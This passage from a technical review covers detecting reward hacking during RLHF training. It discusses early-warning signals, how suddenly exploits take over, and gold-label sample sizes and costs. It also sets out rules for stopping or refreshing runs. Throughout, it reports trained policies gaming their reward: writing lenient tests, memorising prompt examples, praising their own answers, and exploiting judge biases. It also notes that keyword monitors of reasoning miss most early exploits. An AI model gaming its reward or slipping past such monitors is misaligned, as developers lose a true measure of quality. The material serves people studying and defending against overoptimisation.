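They tried the combination on 32 setups that varied in task, model, training method and judge, with ten checkpoints in each. The median warning came three checkpoints before the policy's win rate with human raters fell below 50%. Three checkpoints is a large part of a run, but the win rate reaches 50% late in the decline. If the raters were comparing the policy with its starting version, a 50% win rate would mean the policy had lost its whole gain. On the reinforcement learning curve, this happens at 2.7 times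 the distance d at which gold reward peaks. If it happened at checkpoint 8 and d grew steadily, gold reward would have peaked around checkpoint 3, and a warning at checkpoint 5 would have been two checkpoints late.

The alarms whose timing the paper reports also came from the correlation tracker, which depends on human scores, not from the cheaper stress test. The tracker raised them at checkpoints 3 and 4 in two summarisation settings. But the published protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during that period, so a tracker following it could not have raised these two.

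The correlation may still be useful. In those settings it fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with one judge and from 0.79 to 0.58 with the other. A developer who already collects gold scores can calculate it without collecting more data, and it might start to fall before the gold average does. But training can also lower it harmlessly by removing the worst answers, which narrows the range of scores.

The stress test caught only 11–18% of exploits that did not depend on format, such as invented facts stated with confidence, so it suits a developer who already suspects that the judge rewards layout.

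Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for answers that differ from what the starting policy wrote. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, which makes it compress each answer into numbers that keep what helps predict people's preferences and discard the rest. Plotted by these numbers, the starting policy's answers form a cloud. The detector calculates each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the cloud, which gives more weight to departures in directions where the cloud is narrow. If the cloud is roughly normally distributed, the developer can calculate a cut-off distance that about 1% of the starting policy's answers exceed. The warning signal is the share of the current policy's answers beyond that cut-off.

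In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained policies' ordinary answers stayed close to the cloud. The calculation needs no gold labels, so a developer could run it on every batch, and Miao and colleagues propose using it to stop runs early. But this finding doesn't establish how many steps before the gold peak the number of exploited answers starts to rise. The method also needs a reward model trained in this way, so an existing one would have to be retrained.

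### Estimating exploits that are still rare

The research group EleutherAI tried to measure a model's tendency to cheat before cheating was common enough to show up in ordinary samples. The researchers inserted the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit, let the model continue, and counted how often it cheated. They then scaled the result down according to how unlikely the model was to write those opening words itself. To get natural openings, they trained a copy of the model on cheating programs with no reasoning attached and collected the reasoning the copy then wrote.

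The estimates were far too low early in training. At step 15, the estimated rate of cheating was about 0.000005%, while direct sampling found 0.45%. But the slope of the estimates across checkpoints up to step 14 perfectly separated six cases in which cheating later exceeded 10% from ten in which it did not. The average rate of cheating was 6.6% at step 44 and 35% at step 76, so the slope gave a warning roughly 30 to 60 steps before cheating became common.

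This is the longest warning before cheating becomes visible for the amount of data needed, but the test was easy. The researchers trained the model directly on examples of cheating instead of using reinforcement learning, and they knew which exploits to look for. Only two of the ten negative cases came from that model, and the rest came from models trained on different material. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

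The study also found that most early cheating looked accidental. At step 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for intent to cheat would probably have missed most of these exploits.

### Why some exploits take over suddenly

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that true reward dropped sharply in several simulated tasks once agents became capable enough, so the behaviour of weaker agents gave little warning. In later experiments by Akter and colleagues with games, simulated robots and similar tasks, only 24% of failures took hold suddenly, within 10 to 20 episodes, while 67% developed gradually over more than 200 episodes and 9% came and went.

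Many training algorithms compare each answer with its group's average, which helps to explain the sudden cases. If one answer in a group of 16 uses an exploit and gets full reward while the others get none, that answer is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. Training then strongly reinforces the exploit, and does so again each time the policy repeats it.

Chance partly determines when an exploit first appears during training. If an exploit turns up in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 256 answers has a 23% chance of including it, and a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance. Reward hacking can therefore start at quite different times in two runs with identical settings.

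In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of settings. In most runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own lenient tests, and in the rest by memorising the examples in the prompt. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward.

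The starting rate of cheating did not determine when onset came. Some policies that cheated more often before training had a later onset than policies that had cheated less. Changing the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt also shifted the onset, even with the same starting policy.

### How well a pilot run predicts onset

Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes for the larger model ten times each. For each recipe, they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The average error was 23.5%. One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step for each. Without that recipe, the average is 27%, and the errors for individual recipes range from 9% to 45%.

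Most developers can afford only one pilot run rather than five. If onset times are roughly normal, an average error of 27% between two medians of five implies that the onset times of single runs have a standard deviation of about 45% of the median. The onset in one pilot would then differ from the onset in the main run by about half the median, on average. A developer who began close checks at half the pilot's onset step would start too late in about one run in six, even with the same model, prompts and settings. Checking closely from the first step is safer for tasks where a single trick can earn full reward.

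The researchers' simulator, SimHack, gives a better estimate of the typical onset. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that the policy will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. It uses ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how each batch changes these probabilities, then simulates the larger model's training 100 times. Its average error in predicting the median onset was 11.3%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, which is less compute than three runs of the larger model.

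However, a better estimate of the median doesn't make any single run more predictable. A cautious developer would plan around an early onset, such as the 20th percentile. There the simulator did only slightly better than five real runs, with a penalty score of 0.079 against 0.083. The simulator also needs a detector that can label each answer as cheating or not, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has identified.

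A pilot may be more useful for learning how quickly an exploit spreads. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an AI judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer used a chosen shortcut. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bias in six. The date of onset depends on the thresholds chosen, so they calculated it with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

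| Shortcut | Task | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praising its own answer | Following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Praising its own answer | Health questions | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| A fixed format | Following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
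| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares how often the shortcut appeared in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good answers. Shortcuts with higher ratios generally took hold sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. Six runs are too few to base a forecast on, but a developer could use the ratio to decide which known shortcuts to watch first.

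When a shortcut spreads quickly, different thresholds give nearly the same date. The exception is the fixed format, for which the dates span 142 steps. Its use took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. In the other five runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The researchers suggest that the format spread more slowly because it was harder to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each shortcut directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts, compared with 95–100% for the others. A developer can run the same test before training, and the shortcuts that the model produces most easily will probably spread fastest.

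Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the onset. Its best version found all six onsets, five of them within 16 steps of the reference point. But the agent used logs of finished runs and compared early answers with late ones, so the results show how well it can locate an onset afterwards, not how early it could detect one during a run.

### Matching the checks to the speed of change

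Timing alone can delay detection by up to the interval between gold checks plus the time it takes to get the scores back. Suppose a developer samples answers every 50 training steps, and the policy trains for another 30 steps while human raters score them. A problem that begins just after one sample could go unseen for 80 steps, or longer if the first score after that is too noisy to be convincing.

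| Run | Change | Steps it took |
|---|---|---|
| Medical rubric, largest policy (*Rubric Dropout*) | Gold score fell from its peak to an average of 3 points lower | 160–360 |
| Fixed format (Wang and colleagues) | Use of the shortcut rose from 20% to 30% | About 140 |
| Coding with faulty tests (Beigi and colleagues) | Cheating rose from 25% to 40% | About 16 |
| The same policy after training on gold tests (Beigi and colleagues) | Cheating rose from 3% to 25% | 22 |

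An 80-step delay would leave time to act in the first two runs. In the coding runs, the whole change could happen between two gold checks, so the developer would need to look at every batch.

In coding, a developer can often collect gold scores on every batch by running a fuller set of tests, without rewarding the policy for passing them. This would also have revealed the early decline that did not show up in Beigi and colleagues' count of outright cheating. Gold scores for essays or medical advice cost too much to collect this often. For these tasks, a developer can count known shortcuts in every batch and track answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit and, with a suitable reward model, the share of outliers.

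For agents that work in several turns, the number of turns is another signal that is easy to measure. *What Broke & Why* reports that it spiked about 15 steps before the training reward fell, and suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning. Because the training reward collapsed in that case, the result is weak evidence about overoptimisation, where the training reward keeps rising.

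These counts don't measure whether the answers have become worse, and a new exploit may leave every count unchanged. They are most useful for deciding when to run a gold check early. If a known shortcut suddenly becomes common, the developer should pause the run until the gold scores are available, because the shortcut may come to dominate the answers within another 20 steps.

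## Working out how many gold labels are needed and what they cost

The number of gold labels a check needs depends mainly on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many labels. Cost limits how often a developer can check with human raters, but it seldom does with an AI judge unless the developer wants to score every batch.

### The sample size for one check

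Suppose raters compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy. The policy wins 60% of comparisons at one checkpoint, and the developer wants to know whether a later checkpoint has fallen to 55%. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and to require an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters. Each checkpoint then needs

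n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. Chance alone pushes a result more than 1.645 standard errors in one direction 5% of the time, and the extra 0.842 gives the 80% power. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a single win-or-lose label. For 60% and 55%, n is 6.18 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,200 labels at each checkpoint.

Raters can instead compare the two checkpoints' answers directly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a policy that beats the opponent 60% of the time should beat one that wins 55% of the time in 55.1% of comparisons. The developer tests that figure against 50%:

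n = 6.18 × 0.25 / (0.551 − 0.5)² ≈ 600

These 600 labels cover both checkpoints, because there is only one win rate to estimate instead of two.

| Fall in win rate | Labels at each checkpoint, fixed opponent | Labels in all, head to head |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 300 | 155 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,200 | 600 |
| 60% to 57.5% | 4,800 | 2,300 |

The head-to-head figures are less certain because they depend on the assumption that a policy that does well against one opponent will do well against another. That may not hold if the policy has picked up a habit that raters like only when the other answer is plain.

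For gold scores on a continuous scale, each checkpoint needs 2(1 − r) × 6.18 / Δ² scored answers, where Δ is the fall in standard deviations and r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt. The table applies this formula to the falls in the earlier illustrative run.

| Loss of peak gain | Fall (standard deviations) | Answers per checkpoint, different prompts | Answers per checkpoint, same prompts, r = 0.5 |
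|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 1,530 | 760 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 380 | 190 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 95 | 48 |

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect on human ratings of machine translation. Comparing two systems on different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance of the difference by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. That corresponds to an r of roughly 0.14 to 0.64, so assuming an r of 0.5 is plausible but not cautious.

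These figures assume independent labels, but several labels on the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt has m labels with correlation c, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)c times as many labels. With three labels per prompt and c = 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so 600 labels are only as informative as 375 independent ones. Labeling 600 prompts once each is therefore better than labeling 200 prompts three times, unless new prompts are hard to find.

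### The bill for ten checks

Ten head-to-head checks of 600 labels each require 6,000 labels in total. For ordinary raters, Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges companies a 42.857% fee on top (*What is your pricing?*). At $12, the total is $17.14 an hour. Skilled raters cost more. Prolific's recruitment notice *AI Training Expert* mentions pay of up to $25 an hour, or $35.71 if the same fee applies.

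Providers charge for AI judges by the token. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy ended with answers of about 5,800 characters, or 1,450 tokens at the four characters per token given in Anthropic's *Pricing*. To compare two such answers, a judge would read about 3,500 tokens, including the question and instructions, and might write a short verdict of 500 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20.

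| Gold source | Assumed work per label | Cost per label | Cost of 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 5 minutes | $1.43 | $8,570 |
| Skilled raters | 15 minutes | $8.93 | $53,570 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3,500 tokens in, 500 out | $0.048 | $288 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,500 tokens in, 500 out | $0.060 | $360 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,500 tokens in, 500 out | $0.0013 | $8 |

The bill scales with the assumed minutes and token counts. A judge that reasons for 5,000 tokens before each verdict would raise the Claude Fable 5.2 bill to about $1,490. Both companies charge half price for batch processing, which returns results later. Specialists could cost far more than the skilled raters in the table. Doctors would cost $225,000, assuming $150 an hour and 15 minutes a label.

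Human labels also take time. At 15 minutes each, 600 labels take 150 hours, or about two working days for ten people. During that time, policy training either pauses or continues.

Better raters reduce the number of labels needed, but not by enough to justify their price if mistakes are purely random. If raters choose the worse answer 20% of the time at random, a true win rate of 55.1% is measured as 53.1%, and the check needs about 1,650 labels instead of 600. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it needs 930. Skilled labels cost six times as much as ordinary ones in the table, so buying more ordinary labels is cheaper. The reason to pay for skilled raters is that a policy may have learned to exploit mistakes that ordinary raters share, and more ordinary labels won't average those out.

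Published AI-judge setups show why developers keep gold out of the training loop. In *Rubric Dropout*, the proxy judge cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The gold judge cost $3 and $15, or 20 and 25 times as much. One call marked all the criteria for an answer. If a call used 2,500 input and 500 output tokens, gold would cost $15 for a check of 1,000 medical answers and $450 for all 30 such checks in a 600-step run. With 16 answers to each of 100 prompts per step (the 100 is a guess), the run would produce 960,000 training answers. Marking them all would cost about $14,400 with the gold judge and $650 with the proxy.

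The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is much more expensive per answer, because each criterion takes three calls, one to each frontier judge. With 300 prompts and ten criteria each, a check would take 9,000 calls. GPT-5.4, one of the three judges, currently costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens from OpenAI. At 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call, its 3,000 calls would cost $24, and the whole panel would cost about $72 if the other two judges cost the same. Having each judge mark all of an answer's criteria in one call would cut the total to 900 calls, though one verdict might then influence the next.

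### Correcting cheap scores with a few gold labels

A developer who wants human gold but can't afford 600 labels a check can combine a few of them with many cheap scores. The method is called prediction-powered inference. A cheap judge scores a large pool of N answers, people label a random sample of n answers, and the cheap judge scores those n as well. The estimate of average gold reward is

estimate = gold average on the sample + λ × (cheap average on the pool − cheap average on the sample)

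Suppose the cheap judge scores the policy as winning 58% of 6,000 comparisons. On the 300 comparisons that people also labelled, the policy wins 55% according to the cheap judge and 50% according to the people. With λ = 0.7, the estimated win rate is 50 + 0.7 × (58 − 55) = 52.1%. The estimate is above 50% because the judge's lower score on the 300 indicates that they were harder than average for the policy. The judge's bias in the policy's favour raises both of its averages equally, so it cancels out. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the judge is, so even the reward model being exploited can serve as the cheap judge.

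The best λ makes the estimate as precise as possible. When the pool is very large, nearly all the noise comes from the labelled sample, where each answer contributes its gold score minus λ times its cheap score. The variance of that quantity is

Var(gold) − 2λ × Cov(gold, cheap) + λ² × Var(cheap)

The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(gold, cheap) / Var(cheap), where it equals Var(gold) × (1 − ρ²), with ρ the correlation between the two scores. The number of labels needed is proportional to this variance, so it is also multiplied by 1 − ρ². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into sample-size formulas for several designs. They add that when both scores are yes-or-no marks, no unbiased method can achieve a smaller factor in large samples. With other kinds of score, replacing λ times the cheap score with a curve fitted to the gold labels may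 save more labels.

With ρ = 0.7, the factor is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which reduces the 600 labels to 306. The saving is smaller when the pool of answers is finite. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 321 labels per check for a pool of 6,000 answers and 428 for a pool of 600.

Ten checks of 321 ordinary labels would cost $4,590 instead of $8,570. Scoring the pools with GPT-5.6 Luna would add $78, but scoring them with Claude Fable 5.2 would add $2,880 and use up most of the saving. With skilled raters, the method would save about $22,000 even after paying for the stronger judge. The policy also has to generate the additional answers, preferably to new prompts.

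Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six translation datasets in which every text had a human score. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with their scores and 800 with the scores hidden, then compared pairs of systems. With a language model's scores alone, intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time contained it only about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined estimate contained it close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than those from human scores alone.

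With small samples, however, the usual normal-theory test can raise too many false alarms, partly because the developer estimates λ and the variance from the same few labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi recommend a permutation test in that case, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences many times to estimate how large a fall could occur by chance. It has less power than the normal-theory test.

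### How large a correlation to expect

In a check on whether the policy has got worse, the number of gold labels a cheap judge saves depends on how well its score differences between checkpoints correlate with the gold differences. A judge may correctly score answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones but fail to rank two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt. Its scores would then correlate highly with gold scores but save few gold labels.

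For head-to-head labels, you can work out the correlation ρ from how often the judge agrees with people. If both choose each checkpoint about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate, minus one.

| Agreement with gold | ρ | Labels needed instead of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.37 | 519 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 450 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 306 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 114 |

A ρ of 0.7 therefore requires 85% agreement, which is optimistic for ordinary preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers and found 68.34% agreement. At that rate, the cheap scores would reduce the number of gold labels needed by about 13%. A stronger judge may not help much, because people disagree with one another about as often as GPT-5.2 disagreed with them.

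*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a theoretical limit on how many gold labels a judge can save. If a model's answers are either right or wrong, and the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of gold labels needed, however many cheap marks the developer collects.

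Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the gold labels, is 0.44. In the worst case, the judge passes every answer. It still agrees with gold on 900 of them, but its marks carry no information and save no labels. A judge with 90% agreement can therefore save anywhere from none to 44% of the labels, so a high agreement rate alone is a poor reason to expect a saving.

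Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong marks, the judges saved less than half of the labels in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU the saving was often far smaller. Using a judge's confidence instead of a right-or-wrong mark helped somewhat. In earlier work that they review, the method seldom raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

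The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the head-to-head checks above, because it requires the judge's agreement rate to be no higher than the policy's own score. When a policy wins 55% of comparisons, the judge will usually agree with people more than 55% of the time. A judge with 90% agreement on evenly split comparisons would save 64% of the labels. But GPT-4 never saved half on MT-Bench, which also used comparisons. Half is a sensible upper limit on the savings when planning, and a developer without pilot data should assume much smaller savings.

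The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can cut the labels needed to a quarter. Checking a proof against a reference solution might qualify, but judging which of two essays is better probably wouldn't.

### Why the correlation has to be measured again each time

A correlation measured on the starting policy may not last, because training favours answers the proxy misjudges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the rising share of wrong credits suggests that ρ was falling, although they did not measure it.

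Their study and *Rubric Dropout* both used GPT-4o-mini to mark medical rubrics, so they allow a rough comparison of its marks before and after training. In one study, before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the gold panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%. If the panel passed between a quarter and a half of the criteria, ρ was between 0.57 and 0.66. In the other study, the two judges' marks at step 600 give a ρ of only 0.21. GPT-4o-mini was passing 88% of criteria by then, so its marks hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones. With this drop in ρ, the saving in labels would fall from 32–43% to under 5%.

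The two studies used different policies, prompts and gold judges, so the comparison doesn't prove that training caused the whole drop. But a developer who assumes that ρ stays constant risks collecting too few labels. With ρ = 0.6, a check needs 384 labels instead of 600. If ρ has since dropped to 0.21, a check with 384 labels has a 65% chance of noticing the fall it is meant to detect, instead of 80%. The estimate is still unbiased but noisier, and if the developer also keeps the old λ, it can become noisier than an estimate from the gold labels alone.

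The correction for the judge's bias also has to be estimated again at each checkpoint. Dorner and colleagues point out that this bias can vary greatly between models, so it must be estimated separately for each one, and each checkpoint counts as a new model. A developer who labelled 300 answers at step 100 can't use them to correct the judge's scores at step 300.

Re-estimating ρ costs nothing extra because the labelled sample already has both scores. With 300 labels and a true ρ of 0.7, the estimate will usually be within 0.06. A cautious plan is to buy about 300 labels, calculate ρ, and buy as many more as the formula requires. The developer should base the second batch on ρ alone, because letting it depend on whether the policy seems to have got worse raises the false-alarm rate. Using a cheap judge that played no part in training should also slow the decline in ρ, because the policy gets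 no reward for exploiting that judge.

### Choosing which answers to label

Gold labels are most informative where the cheap judge is unreliable. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the answers into groups, labels a random sample from each and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation, within that group, of the gold score minus λ times the cheap judge's score.

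Suppose an automatic check flags 20% of answers for hitting the length limit or using a known shortcut, and the standard deviation is 0.5 among flagged answers and 0.2 among the rest. The flagged group should get (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 38%, of the labels. This allocation gives the same precision with about 18% fewer labels than sampling each group in proportion to its size. It also nearly doubles the share of labels that go to flagged answers, which helps anyone looking for the exploit.

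Each group's win rate has to be weighted by the group's share of the policy's answers. Suppose flagged answers make up 20% of the policy's output but 40% of the gold labels. If ordinary answers win 60% of comparisons and flagged ones 30%, the policy's true win rate is 54%. A plain average of the labels would give 48%, and the developer would see a fall that never happened. The shares also need recounting at each check, since flagged answers may become more common as training continues.

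*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses groups in a related way, by letting the judge's rates of wrong passes and wrong fails differ between kinds of output. But grouping doesn't remove the limit on how many labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely did better than doubling the labels.

Active sampling gives each answer its own probability of being labelled, usually higher when the judge seems unsure. Dividing each labelled correction by that probability gives more weight to answers that were unlikely to be selected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on combining judges with human labels assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although newer methods let the choice of answers depend on labels already collected.

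Active sampling is risky for detecting overoptimisation because the judge may be most confident about the very answers that exploit it, and those answers would seldom be labelled. If one were labelled, its correction might get a hundred times the weight it would have in a simple random sample and swing the whole estimate. A developer can prevent this by choosing half the answers to label completely at random. Every answer then has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a simple random sample, so no correction gets more than double the weight.

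### Labels for measuring and labels for retraining

Money spent on checks can't be spent on the refresh. The 6,000 labels in the ten-check budget are three times the 2,000 comparisons below which Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models did little better than chance. How many a refresh needs is a separate question, but the developer should set aside money for it before the run, because detecting a fall is of little use if there is no money left for new comparisons.

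Measurement and retraining also need different samples. Measurement needs answers chosen with known probabilities, on the same prompts as before. Retraining benefits from a sample with many answers that the reward model gets wrong, and these don't have to be reweighted to give a fair average. To save money, a developer can run fewer full checks and use signals that need no gold labels, such as answer length, to decide when to run them. This is better than making each check much smaller, because using 150 head-to-head labels instead of 600 reduces the chance of detecting the same fall from 80% to about 34%.

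Some labels can be used first for evaluation and then for training. A head-to-head check produces comparisons between answers the policy has recently written, which are the kind of data used to train a reward model. Once the developer has decided to refresh the reward model, those comparisons can go into the training set, and a new held-out set has to replace them. At the prices above, replacing one set of 600 costs about $860 with ordinary raters and $5,360 with skilled ones.

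## Writing the trigger rule

A trigger should stop a run soon after the gold score peaks without interrupting runs that are still improving. These aims conflict because waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table lists the main rules, from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Rule | Stop when | What it needs | How it usually errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The step count reaches S, 2S, 3S and so on | No measurements | Too early in some runs, too late in others |
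| KL budget | KL distance reaches K | A pilot run that went past its peak | Misses exploits that appear sooner than in the pilot |
| Gap threshold | Proxy minus gold exceeds c | Both scores on one scale | Stops runs that are still improving |
| Consecutive declines | Gold falls at k checks in a row | Regular gold scores | Mistakes noise for decline, or waits too long if k is large |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated falls exceed h | Gold scores, their standard errors and a saved copy | False alarms build up in long runs |
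| Sequential test | Accumulated evidence reaches a fixed limit | New comparisons with a saved copy | Misses small falls |

### Refreshing on a schedule

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early schedule. The researchers trained a policy for 2 million episodes and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, at evenly spaced numbers of labels. Labels arrived fastest at the start:

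labels after a share x of training = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − x)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected beforehand and N is the final number. Half of the new labels, and so about half of the retraining, came in the first 29% of the run. Training paused if the labellers fell behind. Collecting labels during training mattered for summarisation but not for simpler tasks that only changed a text's style.

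Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers then talked to the new policies and supplied the next labels. The crowdworkers rated the resulting models as significantly better, which is evidence for updating the models but not for doing so weekly.

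*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, but this doesn't imply that it trained a new reward model every week. As the policies improved, labellers rated far more pairs as nearly equal, so each later label probably contained less information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons and a reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

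Retraining practice in 2025 and 2026 varies. Chang and colleagues at Amazon trained against one open reward model without retraining it and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Four of the project's reward models date from 23 September to 29 December 2024, at intervals of 25, 31 and 41 days.

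Their results show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. The September model agreed with 72.5% of the labels in its own batch but only 57.2% of those in October's batch. Random guessing would agree with 50%. The next two models showed similar drops. A developer could use such a drop as a trigger for retraining, but it may exaggerate how outdated the model is. If the newer pairs are closer in quality, as they were for Llama 2, even a good reward model will agree with labellers less often.

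### Updating the reward model at every step

The shortest possible schedule retrains the reward model at every training step, and two recent systems come close to this. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use computers, play text games and write code. Their reward model judges each of the agent's actions as good or bad. The researchers combine these verdicts with the final outcome, success or failure, to score each action, and they reward the reward model when its verdict has the same sign as the combined score. Compared with a fixed reward model, this updating raised the agent's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% on household tasks in a text game and from 48.3% to 49.6% on computer tasks.

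In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers and explain its choice. A second model, MetaRM, scored the explanations. At every iteration, the researchers first updated MetaRM on examples with human-written critiques, then used it to score the rest. MetaRM's accuracy stayed high throughout training, while a frozen copy's accuracy gradually fell. The whole method increased the time per step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

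Both systems have a source of truth that is easy to apply to new output. An agent's task either succeeds or fails, and a language model can compare a new explanation with a critique a person wrote long ago. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes an earlier system, DR-Tulu, whose rubric store also changes along with the policy. People can't supply new preferences at every step, so most developers who depend on them have to refresh the reward model in batches. Even a developer who updates it continuously needs separate gold labels to decide when to stop.

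### Budgets and gap limits

A KL budget stops the run at a distance fixed in advance, usually a little below where a pilot run peaked. Moderate errors in that distance do little harm. In the illustrative run, the peak was at 20 nats, and estimates from early gold scores could range from 13 to 33. Stopping at 13 would lose 2% of the peak gain, and stopping at 33 would lose less than 4%. But the budget doesn't protect against an exploit that takes hold much earlier than in the pilot, and onset can vary widely between identical runs.

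A budget is also sensible after a refresh. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired reward functions in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. New policies trained on them did nearly as well as possible in all three, but the glucose monitoring policy got worse when trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They recommend training for the same number of steps as in the repair. None of these tasks involves language, so this evidence is only suggestive.

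Nie and colleagues at Meta limit proxy reward instead of distance. When their reward model compared version 12 of their chatbot model with the previous version, version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, active users' engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The team now keeps the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is easy to apply, but it comes from a single failure among eight public releases. Version 12 also used far more emojis, and engagement isn't the same as quality.

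A gap threshold stops the run when proxy reward exceeds gold reward by more than c. This works badly. In the rubric experiments described earlier, any threshold that stopped the science run late in training would also have stopped the medical run, which had a slightly larger gap but had lost far less gold reward.

A better rule requires the proxy reward to rise while the gold reward falls. Between steps 320 and 460 of the creative-writing run by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell by 301 points. They fitted the two Elo scales separately, so the difference between the two ratings is meaningless, but the direction of each change is clear. On the usual Elo scale, a 301-point fall means the earlier policy would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. As few as 20 labels would probably have been enough to detect that fall.

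### Waiting for several declines in a row

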